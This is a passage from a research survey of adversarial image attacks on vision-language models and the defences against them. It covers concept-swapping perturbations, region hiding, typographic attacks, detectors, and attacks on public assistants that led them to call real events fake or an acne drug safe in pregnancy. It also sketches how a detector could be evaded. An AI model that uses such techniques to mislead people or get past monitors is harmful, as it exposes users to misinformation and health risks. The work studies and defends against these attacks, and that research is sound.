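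Nothing in L keeps the other patches from changing, and the perturbation may alter any pixel in the image, including those far from the dog. The program also recalculates the threshold at every step, so it always selects some patches. Once the original patches no longer resemble "dog", it can select others that now resemble "dog" more. The park is therefore preserved only if changing the selected features happens not to affect it.

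### The scores and their half marks

The main test used 300 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. GPT-4o picked a prominent object in each photograph and a clearly different replacement from the same broad category, such as a raccoon for a bulldog. The target models then described each picture in one sentence and answered three questions about the object, none of which named it.

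GPT-4o also marked the answers, giving 1 to those that mentioned the target and not the source, 0 to those that mentioned the source and not the target, and 0.5 to all others. The table gives the average marks for V-Attack and M-Attack.

| Model | Captions, V-Attack | Captions, M-Attack | Questions, V-Attack | Questions, M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.504 | 0.370 | 0.453 | 0.363 |
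| InternVL2 | 0.536 | 0.405 | 0.555 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.636 | 0.398 |
| GPT-4o | 0.668 | 0.544 | 0.597 | 0.475 |
| Average | 0.567 | 0.450 | 0.560 | 0.411 |

The paper calls these numbers attack success rates and gives the average improvement as 36%, which matches the gain on questions, but the gain on captions is 26%. Both scores are averages that include partial credit, so they don't show how many attacks fully succeeded. A caption score of 0.567 could mean that 57% of the attacks fully succeeded and the rest failed, or that 13% fully succeeded and the rest earned half credit.

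An attack can also earn half marks by damaging the answers without producing the intended concept. When the attack was meant to turn an elephant into a rhinoceros, answers that named a dinosaur earned 0.5. An attack that made every answer vague or irrelevant would also average 0.5. But weak attacks scored low, with the 2023 text target reaching at most 0.051 on any of the four models, which shows that half marks are rare without real interference. Three other language models using the same marking rules gave almost the same averages as GPT-4o, so the choice of judge matters less than the rules.

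V-Attack also scored well on some newer commercial models, all of them from 2025.

| Model | Captions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.534 | 0.405 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.453 | 0.440 |
| Claude 4 | 0.263 | 0.217 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 0.589 | 0.378 |
| Gemini 2.5, thinking mode | 0.472 | 0.461 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 0.441 | 0.443 |

Claude was the hardest model to attack, as it had been for M-Attack. Reasoning did not clearly protect models. In one example, o3 generated a plan to use the animal's biological features, analysed the picture for 12 seconds and identified a dog as a cat. But o3 and GPT-5 did much better when answering questions than when writing captions, which may be because a question about the object makes these models examine it more carefully.

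### Which parts of the method mattered

The researchers ran the same attack on patch features, with the same encoders, crops and selection of patches, to compare the two kinds of feature directly. This version scored lower on every model they tested, for both captions and questions.

Removing the patch selection step also lowered the score on DeepSeek-VL's questions, from 0.636 to 0.463. Removing the extra round of attention lowered it to 0.521 but hardly changed the caption score. Concentrating on the object therefore makes the attack stronger, apart from any effect it has on sparing the background.

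The choice of surrogates made the biggest difference. When the researchers used only ViT-L/14, the encoder inside LLaVA, the caption score rose to 0.554 on LLaVA and fell to 0.210 on DeepSeek-VL, whose encoder is quite different. Attacking the values in that encoder's last four blocks, rather than only the last one, raised these scores to 0.64 and 0.325.

The results were weaker on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With three surrogates, V-Attack's caption scores on the open models were between 0.42 and 0.47 at a budget of 16/255, and between 0.29 and 0.35 at 8/255. An attack on all the patch features scored 0.04 to 0.10 lower in each case.

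A later attack, in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), also swaps one object for another. In its examples, the same altered image changes the model's output across several tasks, including the caption, the label for a region, and the objects it detects and locates. This suggests that the attack alters how the model represents the object and doesn't just exploit the phrasing of answers in one task.

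### Adding the target without removing the source

V-Attack gives half marks both to answers that mention both objects and to answers that mention neither. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, separated these outcomes. Their white-box attack replaces a whole scene by matching each visual token to the token at the same position in the target picture. They asked Qwen3-VL what the main object was, whether the target was present, and whether the source was present. A replacement counted as complete only if it passed all three questions.

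On 469 image pairs with a budget of 4/255, the model confirmed the target 80.6% of the time, but the replacement was complete only 38.2% of the time. At 2/255, the figures were 35.0% and 8.7%. The target therefore often appeared while the source was still present.

When Zhang and colleagues adapted an attack that works on the image's overall representation, the model's output denied the source in 31% of cases at 16/255 but named the target in only about 0.5%. Removing the source therefore did not supply the target, which supports V-Attack's use of separate terms for the two.

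The model often merged the two scenes into one plausible description. When the attack replaced a dog with a cat, for example, the model described the target picture's tabby lying on the sunlit stone steps of the original. The attack was meant to replace the steps too, so part of the background can survive even when an attack isn't designed to preserve it. A few examples of an unchanged background are therefore weak evidence that an attack is precise.

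### Hiding a region

Sometimes the person altering the image wants to remove a concept without replacing it. Erasure attacks had done this to the concept lists of bottleneck models, and *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) did it to VLMs to protect privacy. For example, a user might want friends to see everything in a holiday photograph but not want a model to read one part of it. Blurring that part would hide it from the friends too.

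VIP (Visual Information Protection) starts from a box R drawn around the private region. It looks for a perturbation that minimizes

Σ over blocks and heads of [ Σᵢ Σⱼ∈R Aᵢⱼ + λ Σⱼ∈R |vⱼ| ]

where a head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a block. The first term reduces the attention that all patches pay to the region, and the second shrinks the values that the region would pass on. Whereas V-Attack changes the meaning of the values, VIP tries to silence them, and it does so in early blocks, before their content has spread.

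The researchers tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the models had correctly detected the object in the box. Afterwards they asked each model directly whether the object was there. The table shows how often each model still detected it.

| Model | Attention term only | Value term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.0% | 58.3% | 1.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 28.6% | 10.6% | 10.5% |
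| BLIP-2 | 14.1% | 10.7% | 6.1% |

The difference between the models may come from the depth of the attack, which covered only the first block in LLaVA and the first 24 in the other two. Extending it to 32 blocks in BLIP-2 brought detection back up to 65.4%. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest that a vector so deep in the network no longer corresponds to its original patch. That would be a problem for V-Attack, which locates objects in the last block. But the images from this run were almost identical to the originals, and the program finished sooner than at any other depth, so the search may have stopped too early.

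The main VIP results came from attacks with no perturbation limit, and the changes were visible in flat areas such as a clear sky. With a limit of 20/255, detection rose to 30.8% on BLIP-2 and 39.6% on InstructBLIP. Each attack also used the target model's own encoder, so the tests don't show that users would get the same protection from a closed assistant.

### Whether the rest of the picture survived

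V-Attack's scoring checks only for the source and target words. One caption got full marks for changing bananas to an apple, even though it also described a small insect inside the apple. M-Attack would also get full marks for replacing the entire scene, as long as the new scene contained the target object. The comparison therefore shows that V-Attack inserts the target more often, but the paper offers only examples as evidence that it leaves more of the picture intact.

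VIP's developers did measure the attack's effect on the rest of the image, by comparing captions from before and after it. The average similarity was 0.51 for LLaVA and 0.30 for the other two models, on a scale where identical captions score 1. These scores are hard to judge because the hidden box covered more than 60% of the image on average, so a caption that left out its contents should differ from the original.

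*ADVEDM* (2025), which predates V-Attack by two months, studies how to mislead the models that steer cars and robot arms. Attacks that replaced the whole scene tended to produce error messages, such as a report that the requested objects were not on the table, and the machine then did nothing. To cause a believable wrong decision, an attack had to change one object and leave the rest of the scene alone.

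The removal version pushes the image's summary vector away from the object's name and makes the object's patches resemble blank ones. A third term, which V-Attack lacks, keeps the features of all other patches close to their original values, weighted by attention. The addition version uses a generated picture of the new object as its guide, because the researchers found that text worked poorly for changing individual patches.

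With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and access to each target model's encoder, the attack removed a concept in 76.8% of image descriptions and added one in 70.2%. Although it was designed to protect the background, descriptions across five open models kept only 66.7% of the meaning of the other objects after removal and 71.6% after addition, compared with 11% to 19% under earlier attacks.

In two sets of 100 road scenes, the models made the decision that would have suited the altered scene in 72% to 81% of cases, compared with fewer than 20% under the earlier attacks. For the robot arm, removal succeeded 68.8% of the time and addition 64.5%.

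Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, argue that silencing a region causes new errors because the language model generates content to replace the missing features. In one example, VIP hid a person in a park, and the model reported a fire hydrant that wasn't there. Their method makes the region's features in the encoder resemble those of the background. It matches their average and spread to the background's, rebuilds each feature as a weighted average of background features, and penalizes changes elsewhere. In the same park scene, the person disappeared from the caption while the pigeons and the bench remained.

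They counted how many of the objects in the original caption were still in the new one. On ImageNet, VIP kept 57% to 62% of them and the new method kept 81% to 86%. On COCO, where scenes are more crowded, VIP kept 42% to 48% and the new method kept 77% to 82%. The count includes the hidden object, so a successful attack can't reach 100%. Hiding one of six objects, for instance, leaves at most 83%. These results suggest that the new method removed very few objects besides the one it was meant to hide.

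But the comparison probably put VIP at a disadvantage. Both methods could change pixel values by at most 0.2, or 51 steps out of 255, and VIP's developers had already found that captions were much less like the originals under this limit than without one.

Guesmi and Shafique also report that the new method cut invented objects from 41–58% of the objects mentioned to 14–23%. This result may not be separate evidence from the share of objects kept. The two measures are defined differently, so there is no reason for them to add up to 100%, yet they do in 23 of the 24 results for attacked images.

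### Sparse features as a possible target

A word such as "dog" is an imprecise target because its direction in CLIP's space may also encode related concepts, such as leashes and parks. Sparse autoencoder features tend to be closer to a single concept, and an attacker could also use them to check which other concepts had changed. So far, researchers have switched such features on and off in VLMs only by intervening inside the model, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* and *Sparse CLIP*, rather than by changing the image.

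An outsider would have to find pixels that produce the same effect, and no published image attack seems to do this yet. The closest evidence comes from text. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that small changes to a sentence can switch off chosen features in the language model Gemma 2. Images may well be easier to attack this way, because an attacker can change them in finer steps.

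## 2025 to 2026: defences inside and around the image encoder

Changing the prompt, for example by describing a logo or telling an image generator to ignore text, gives limited protection against a planted concept. Other defences change the encoder, monitor its activations or clean the image first. Each works against only some kinds of manipulation, and few developers have tested theirs against an attacker who knows how it works.

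### Training the encoder on attacked images

Adversarial fine-tuning continues CLIP's training on perturbed images, so it is a defence against faint perturbations. Mao and colleagues introduced a version called TeCoA in 2022. Like Robust Concept Learning, it searches for the most harmful perturbation of each training image and adjusts the weights, here the encoder's weights θ, to reduce the harm:

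minimize over θ the average of: max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of −log p( y | x + δ )

Here p(y | x + δ) is the share that CLIP's softmax gives to the correct label y.

TeCoA needs labelled images, and nothing in its objective keeps the embeddings of other images where they were. In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the labels with the output of the original encoder f₀. Their method, FARE, minimizes the average of

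max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of | f(x + δ) − f₀(x) |²

so that an attacked image gets the embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean one. The new embeddings stay close to the old ones, which lets a developer put the new encoder into an assistant such as LLaVA without retraining the language model.

Both methods reduce accuracy on clean images. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ordinary CLIP on 16 image datasets. Clean accuracy averaged 63.6% for ordinary CLIP, 50.1% for FARE and 43.6% for TeCoA. Under PGD with a budget of 1/255, ordinary CLIP fell to about 1%, while FARE scored 48.9% and TeCoA 42.3%. TeCoA lowered clean accuracy from 63.9% to 56.3% on ImageNet, which supplied the fine-tuning images, but from 84.8% to 30.6% on photographs of food.

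The scores under attack look too high. TeCoA labelled 5.2% of clean aircraft photographs correctly and 7.9% of attacked ones, but an attack computed on TeCoA itself should not make it more accurate. Nie and colleagues probably computed the perturbations on ordinary CLIP and then gave the images to the fine-tuned encoders. If so, the scores measure resistance to a transfer attack. The hardened classifier of Mądry and colleagues also withstood transfer attacks better than white-box attacks.

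Fine-tuning also takes more compute as encoders grow. Nie and colleagues describe a shift towards adversarial prompt tuning, which freezes the encoder and trains a few extra vectors in the prompt, and towards defences that work at inference time without training. In their tests at 4/255, several of these newer defences failed almost completely, while FARE and TeCoA lost little.

### When the attacker knows the defence

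An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. This is simple against a fine-tuned encoder, because the attacker only has to run PGD on the new weights. It is harder when the defence adds a step that blocks the gradient. For example, a filter that rounds pixel values has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. PGD then fails because it has no direction to follow, even though images that would fool the model still exist.

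In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden or scrambled gradients, and new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. One technique runs the defence as usual on the forward pass but, when computing the gradient, replaces the step that blocks it with a smooth approximation. For instance, if a filter returns nearly the same image it received, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the filter did nothing. When a defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. Adversarial training of the kind Mądry and colleagues used withstood the attacks because it does not depend on hiding the gradient.

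In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. An adaptive test therefore has to be designed for each defence. A good score against standard PGD may mean only that PGD failed to find the images that fool the system.

### Switching off the heads that carry words

*Dyslexify*, a paper listed for ICLR 2026, presents a defence against typographic attacks on CLIP. The researchers first trained simple classifiers on the class token, the vector that summarizes the image, at every layer of the encoder. Information about the object built up gradually across the layers, but information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. The word information came from the attention heads that move information from the image patches to the class token.

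To find the heads responsible, the researchers took 10,000 photographs with little text in them and added words along the bottom edge, so that the program knew which patches contained writing. Each head then gets the score

T = Σ over images of [ Σ over text patches of Aₜ / Σ over all patches of Aₜ ]

where Aₜ is the attention that the class token pays to patch t. A head with a high score attends mostly to the writing. In the smallest model, a few heads scored far above the rest, all of them in the second half of the network.

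The program tests the heads one at a time, starting with the highest score, because a high score doesn't prove that a head causes errors. It sets the head's contribution to the class token to zero and keeps the change only if accuracy on attacked images improves. It stops when accuracy on clean images would fall by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row without improvement. It switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest of the five models, and between 24 and 29 in each of the others.

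*Dyslexify* reports results on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, with a wrong label printed on each image. Accuracy rose by 16.74 to 22.06 percentage points, and the model that gained the most went from 46.7% to 68.8%. Accuracy on the clean images changed by less than a point. One model lost 1.7 points on a clean aircraft dataset and 1.2 on a clean food dataset. On three sets of typographic attacks that include real notes, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points.

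The researchers also tested a version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions. On one set of images, misleading words lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it back to 81.4%.

The defended models are much worse at reading text in images. When CLIP had to pick the word shown in a picture from a list, switching off the heads lowered accuracy by 8 to 30 points. The smallest model's accuracy fell from about 56% to 25% on the shorter lists. The researchers therefore recommend these models only where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text.

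The same study also tested a simpler defence, which runs a text detector on each image and blurs whatever it finds. Under attack, this beat Dyslexify on all five models, by 1.7 to 10.8 points, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original. The test used words printed in common fonts, which a detector should find easily, so the gap might be narrower for handwriting or lettering that blends into a scene. Running the detector on every image also takes extra time, while the modified encoder adds none.

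The researchers acknowledge that adaptive attacks are standard practice but consider them infeasible here, because a typographic attack gives no gradient to follow. But an attacker doesn't need a gradient, since Qraitem and colleagues searched for words and logos using only the model's answers. Anyone could run the same search on a defended model, because its weights are public. The search might also find logos without writing, which other attention heads may process.

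### Finding the heads without labels

Dyslexify's score shows where a head attends but not what it passes on. The method in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, from July 2026, takes both into account. Each patch j contributes a value vector vⱼ, weighted by the attention Aⱼ. The program draws many random directions u in the head's vector space and calculates how far extra attention to each patch would increase the head's output along u:

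Aⱼ · ( vⱼ · u − Σₖ Aₖ (vₖ · u) )

This value is large when the class token already attends to the patch and the patch contains more of u than the average. The program averages the positive results over the text patches, does the same for the other patches, and divides the first average by the sum of the two. A head with no preference for writing scores about 0.5. The program then selects the heads that score well above the others in their layer.

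The researchers justify using random directions by proving that a large enough set will include one that isolates the writing. But the score averages over all the directions rather than using only that one, so the proof doesn't explain why the average works, and the evidence that it does is experimental.

The program needs the locations of the added words but no labels for what the images show, and it doesn't have to measure accuracy after each change. It took less than a minute per model on 1,280 images. Dyslexify took between one and seven hours on a full training set, although its developers found that a much smaller sample selects nearly the same heads.

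The table gives average accuracy over five CLIP models. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, trains an extra word vector to put before each label and does not change the image encoder. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are the three datasets with real notes. For the fourth dataset, the researchers used an image editor to add neon signs, billboards and other lettering to ImageNet-100.

| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited-in signs | Clean ImageNet-100 |
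|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify, small sample | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Dyslexify, full training set | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | – | 81.0% |
| Concept localization | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

The newer method beats Dyslexify by 6.1 points on average when both use the small sample. When Dyslexify uses the full training set, the newer method leads by 4.6 points on the first three datasets, though Dyslexify did better on two of those datasets for one of the five models.

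The gains nearly disappear in models that generate text. These models use the features of every image patch, so removing writing from the class token alone is not enough. The researchers therefore switched off the selected heads for every patch. On multiple-choice questions about images with misleading words, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points in Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 and by at most 0.2 points in InternVL3.5. The paper's abstract generously calls this improvement substantial. The method may have missed writing that had already spread through earlier layers, or the language model may have read the letters from what remained. *Dyslexify* lists the same weakness among its limitations and names LLaVA and IP-Adapter as systems it might not protect.

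The words on the signs and notes were not chosen by searching for ones that still work after the attention heads are turned off, so this defence too has not been tested against an adaptive attack.

### Sparse features as an alarm

Sparse autoencoders, which split an encoder's activations into many rarely active features, can also help detect attacks. If a faint perturbation activates features that ordinary photographs rarely activate, a program can count those features and flag the image.

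*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector of this kind, SAEgis. The researchers trained autoencoders with 32,768 features at several points in Qwen2.5-VL. Then they passed clean and attacked images through the model and scored each feature on each image:

score = (highest activation) × log( 1 + number of visual tokens where the feature is active )

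The 256 features whose average score rises most under attack become the alarm features. For a new image, the program counts how many of them are active per visual token. It sets the threshold for this count so that 2% of a set of clean images exceed it, which requires no knowledge of the attack.

The main version averages the counts from three points in the model. The table compares it with a version that uses one point and with two other methods. The first compares ordinary activations with the averages for clean and attacked images. The second, PIP, is a detector that examines attention while the model answers an irrelevant question. "Caught" is the share of attacked images that raised an alarm, and "correct" is the share of alarms that were right. Half of the test images were attacked.

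| Detector | Familiar: caught | Correct | New kind of image: caught | Correct | New attack: caught | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, three points | 97.0% | 97.7% | 96.2% | 93.1% | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| SAEgis, one point | 89.9% | 98.1% | 85.3% | 93.3% | 40.7% | 95.2% |
| Ordinary activations, three points | 98.6% | 97.6% | 99.9% | 71.4% | 96.8% | 99.3% |
| PIP | 92.4% | 97.8% | 70.4% | 96.8% | 83.2% | 97.6% |

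The sparse features helped mainly when the kind of image changed, for example from everyday photographs to medical scans. On familiar kinds of image, even under a new attack, comparing ordinary activations worked just as well and needed no autoencoder. The single-point version caught only 41% of new attacks because it used the projector's output, where the traces of different attacks are less alike than in the encoder's first block.

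The researchers selected features on images from the 2023 attack on Bard and tested them on M-Attack and a close relative of it. The test attacks were similar to the Bard attack, since all three compute a perturbation on CLIP-style surrogates. The tests did not include written words, logos or edited faces, and there is no obvious reason why a natural-looking edit would activate the same features.

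False alarms are a bigger practical problem than the table suggests. When the detector's features and threshold came from medical images, its precision on one set of everyday photographs implies that it flagged 19% to 22% of clean pictures in the tests of the two newer attacks, far above the 2% target. An operator could reduce this by resetting the threshold on clean images from its own users. But even 2% is high when attacks are rare. At that rate, if one upload in 1,000 is attacked and the detector catches 97% of those, about 95% of its alarms will be false. The detector might still be useful for choosing images for a second check.

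The study reports no adaptive attack. An attacker with the autoencoder's weights, which the researchers plan to release, could add a term to the attack objective that keeps the 256 features' activations low. Earlier work found that small changes to a sentence can switch off chosen features in Gemma 2, which suggests that this could work, though nobody seems to have tried it on images in this setting.

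The features in SAEgis have no names, so the operator can't tell from an alarm which concept has changed. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assigns some of an autoencoder's features to chosen concepts, such as "beard" or "eyes". Each of these features is trained to predict whether its concept is present and where it is, while other features are left free to capture the rest. The concept scores are then used to detect images altered with the fast gradient sign method, a weak attack by current standards. The models tested were image classifiers and CLIP, so it is not yet known whether an operator could use named features to see that "dog" has become "cat" inside an assistant.

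### Suppressing a feature in a robot

A robot that detects an attack in the middle of a task still has to decide how to move. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, tried to remove the effect of the attack from the model's activations. They studied vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The attack was an adversarial patch, a square that is visible like a logo but has a pattern computed in the same way as a faint perturbation. It was designed to make the robot's movements wrong, without planting any particular concept.

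The researchers switched the patch on and off during simulated tasks and looked for a sparse feature that rose and fell with it. They also trained a simple classifier to detect the patch from the model's activations. When the classifier raises an alarm, the program changes every vector h in the input to

h − λ · z · d

where z is the feature's activation, d is its direction and λ sets how much of it to remove.

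For the model π0.5, the classifier caught 82% to 85% of the patched frames and wrongly flagged less than 1% of the clean ones. The repair was less effective. The table shows how often the robots completed their tasks when the patch appeared three times, ten times or not at all.

| Model and condition | No defence | Suppression after an alarm | Constant suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, three appearances | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% |
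| π0.5, ten appearances | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% |
| π0.5, no patch | 54.4% | 54.6% | 35.2% |
| SmolVLA, three appearances | 18.6% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| SmolVLA, ten appearances | 6.2% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| SmolVLA, no patch | 41.4% | 36.6% | 19.0% |

Each figure comes from 500 runs, so differences of one or two points could easily be chance. Only the improvement from 26.0% to 32.4% is clearly larger than that. In the same condition, a version with perfect patch detection scored 29.2%, lower than the version that relied on the classifier, which also suggests that chance accounts for a few points.

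Constantly suppressing the feature did great damage because it also contributes to normal behaviour. On SmolVLA, even suppressing it only after an alarm lowered success without an attack by almost five points. This defence would do more harm than good for a robot that rarely encounters a patch.

Horiba and colleagues computed one patch for each robot model and used the same attack to build and test the defence. They left unseen attacks to future work and did not test a patch designed to avoid both the classifier and the feature.

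### Cleaning the image first

Purification tries to undo a perturbation before the model uses the image. Nie and colleagues' method, Contrastive Spectral Rectification, relies on the difference between an image's broad shapes and its fine detail. They measured which parts of the image most affected CLIP's loss and found that 89% to 95% of the gradient's energy lay outside the broad shapes. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore puts most of the perturbation into the detail, and blurring the image removes much of it.

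The program makes a blurred copy x_low and compares the two embeddings:

C(x) = cos( f(x), f(x_low) )

Blurring hardly moves the embedding of a clean photograph but moves that of an attacked one a long way. If C(x) is at least 0.85, the program leaves the image alone. Otherwise it searches for a small correction δ that maximizes

cos( f(x + δ), f(x_low) ) − λ · cos( f(x + δ), f(x) )

The first term pulls the embedding towards that of the blurred copy, and the second pushes it away from that of the suspect image. The search uses three steps of PGD, the same procedure that creates the attack, with a budget of 4/255. Across the 16 datasets, the full method reached 58.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 34.5% when using only a blurred copy. Clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Processing takes about 4 milliseconds for an image that passes the check and 26 for one that needs correction.

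Purification also helped models that write text. V-Attack, from the same research group, cut LLaVA's rate of correct captions to 21%, and purification raised it to 64%. Against M-Attack, purification raised Qwen2.5-VL's rate from 18% to 57%. Even after purification, more than a third of the attacked images misled the models.

The results on CLIP suggest that the attacks were not adaptive. On several datasets, accuracy was higher on the attacked and repaired images than on clean ones, at 31.2% against 22.7% for aircraft. Nie and colleagues suggest that the perturbation itself carries information about the border between labels. An attacker has to know the correct label to push an image away from it. Reversing that push can then move the image closer to the label than it was before the attack, but only if the attacker ignored the defence.

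Purification's advantage also shrinks when the attacker aims for a particular wrong label, as someone planting a concept would. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy after purification was 60.3% when the attack aimed for any wrong label and 46.9% when it aimed for a chosen one. FARE scored 46.7% against the targeted attack, so purification's remaining advantage was its accuracy on clean images, which was 62.5% compared with FARE's 48.0%.

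An attacker who knew about the check could try to keep C(x) above 0.85 so that the repair never starts. Nie and colleagues counter that a perturbation confined to broad shapes needs a budget of about 16/255 to do the damage that 2/255 does in fine detail, and that it leaves visible waves. But M-Attack and V-Attack already use 16/255, and the attacker can still perturb some fine detail as long as C(x) stays above the threshold. Nie and colleagues do not report a test against an adaptive attack, which would show how much protection is left.

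Some manipulations survive blurring. When an attack shifted the colours of the whole picture, CLIP's accuracy was 2.2% without the defence and 3.7% with it, because the blurred copy had the wrong colours too. The defence worked better against a computed patch in one corner, restoring accuracy to 57.3%. An artificially aged face or a large handwritten note would also remain recognizable in the blurred copy, so this kind of purification probably offers little protection against edited content or typographic attacks.

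## 2026: attacks on assistants in public use

People now ask assistants whether a photograph is genuine, which of two products is better or whether a medicine is safe. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) examined how an attacker could exploit this. The ETH Zurich team computed perturbations with ordinary PGD on public CLIP encoders, then tested the images on GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick, and on some public products, including the version of Grok that answers questions on the social network X. The researchers chose an old method because, if the simplest known attack works, a better one should do more damage.

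### Honest answers about the wrong picture

The researchers call the threat AI authority laundering. A user may believe a claim from an assistant that they would distrust from an anonymous account, so the attacker tries to make the assistant repeat the claim.

The attack works even when the model answers honestly and follows its rules. If a photograph of a dangerous drug has the embedding of a vitamin supplement, "safe to take" is a truthful answer about the supplement. A jailbreak, by contrast, makes a model violate its rules, and an instruction written into a picture makes it follow instructions from someone it should ignore. Training a model to be honest and to refuse harmful requests therefore offers no protection against this attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that the attack even depends on such training, because it exploits the model's reputation for honesty.

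An attack must produce an answer that serves the attacker, and the image must not look odd to anyone who sees the conversation. For a news photograph, that person is the user, while for a product listing it may be an auditor who inspects the seller's picture months later.

### What perfect control could not achieve

To plan their attacks, the researchers imagined an attacker with no technical limits, which they call the perception oracle. This attacker chooses one image for the user to see and a separate image or concept for the model to receive, and in some settings also writes the question. The model then answers honestly about what it received. A real perturbation only approximates this, so no attack of this kind can reach a goal that the perception oracle can't.

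An attacker who wants Grok to announce that Elon Musk has died can write a question that Grok can honestly answer with his name. The user sees a headline about the death of a famous billionaire, the model receives a portrait of Musk, and the question is "who is it?" The answer "Elon Musk" is correct for the portrait but spreads a false rumour when people read it beside the headline. If a user instead asked who died today, no picture could make "Elon Musk" an honest answer, because Grok can search the news and would find no report of his death.

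The limit therefore protects claims that are stated openly in the question and that the model can check elsewhere. It gives little protection when the image is the only evidence, as when someone asks which of two watches looks better. It also doesn't cover attacks such as Attention Hijacking, which force the model to output a sentence the attacker chose, because that sentence need not accurately describe any picture.

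### Historical photographs called fake

The researchers took eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 Moon landing, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. They altered each photograph to move its embedding towards that of the text "fake news", with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and asked each model five times whether the photograph was authentic. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers, and an attack counted as successful if the tested model called the event fake.

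| Model | Answers that called the event fake |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |

Each figure comes from 40 answers about the same eight photographs. According to the paper, every model except Claude was fooled in most cases, but Qwen's rate is just under half. For seven of the eight photographs, every model called the event fake at least once, so some users would get the false answer even from the more resistant models.

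It is less clear that the planted concept caused these answers. ChatGPT replied that the Moon landing image appeared altered or synthetic. The image had been altered, so a model that detected the noise could give the same reply without detecting the concept "fake news". The reported results include no rates for the original photographs, or for copies perturbed equally strongly towards an unrelated text. Without these comparisons, the test shows that an attacker can make assistants cast doubt on real events, but not how much of the effect comes from the chosen target. The harm would be much the same either way, because the user asked about the event, not the image file.

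### One public figure mistaken for another

For the identity test, which has a more specific target, the researchers took portraits of ten public figures, including Beyoncé, Donald Trump, Jackie Chan and Taylor Swift, and perturbed each towards the other nine, producing 90 images. They asked four models to name the person in each image. They left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because both declined to identify people in this test.

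| Model | Missed the true identity | Named the intended person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

As in the earlier experiments on objects, hiding a concept was easier than replacing it with a chosen one. The table doesn't show how often the models recognized the unaltered portraits, so the attack may not have caused all the failures in the first column. The second column is stronger evidence because a model would almost never name one particular celebrity by accident, so even 22% is a large effect.

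Attacks succeeded more often when the two people were of the same gender, and least often (23%) when a man's portrait had to be mistaken for a woman's. The success rate was 62% both for pairs of White people and for pairs of South Asian people, while no combination involving Black people exceeded 29%. The researchers warn that these groups are too small for firm conclusions. The South Asian rate, for example, comes from only eight attempts, with two people and four models. Pose, camera angle and skin tone may also explain some of the differences.

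Refusing to identify people protected GPT 5.4 and Claude only some of the time. The researchers perturbed a screenshot of a news article about a drug arrest to resemble a picture of Musk. Grok and Qwen named Musk as the subject in all five attempts, while GPT 5.4 and Claude declined to answer. But with an obituary of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, GPT 5.4 and Claude also named Musk every time, even though the text included Ahn's name. The researchers suggest that the two models declined in the first case because the article was about a crime.

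### Medicines and products

Roaccutane is an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects. The researchers perturbed a photograph of its package to make models mistake it for Natalben, a prenatal supplement, and asked six models whether the product was safe in pregnancy. Five answered yes in all five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized Roaccutane and warned the user.

This attack needed a budget of 32/255, four times that of the main tests and an eighth of the full pixel range, because the models could read the drug's name on the package. It also used a single photograph, so the 25 wrong answers show that the error was consistent for that picture, but not that it would be common for medicines in general. In another example, where there was no printed name to overcome, Grok endorsed eating deadly death caps after the researchers made the photograph resemble edible oyster mushrooms.

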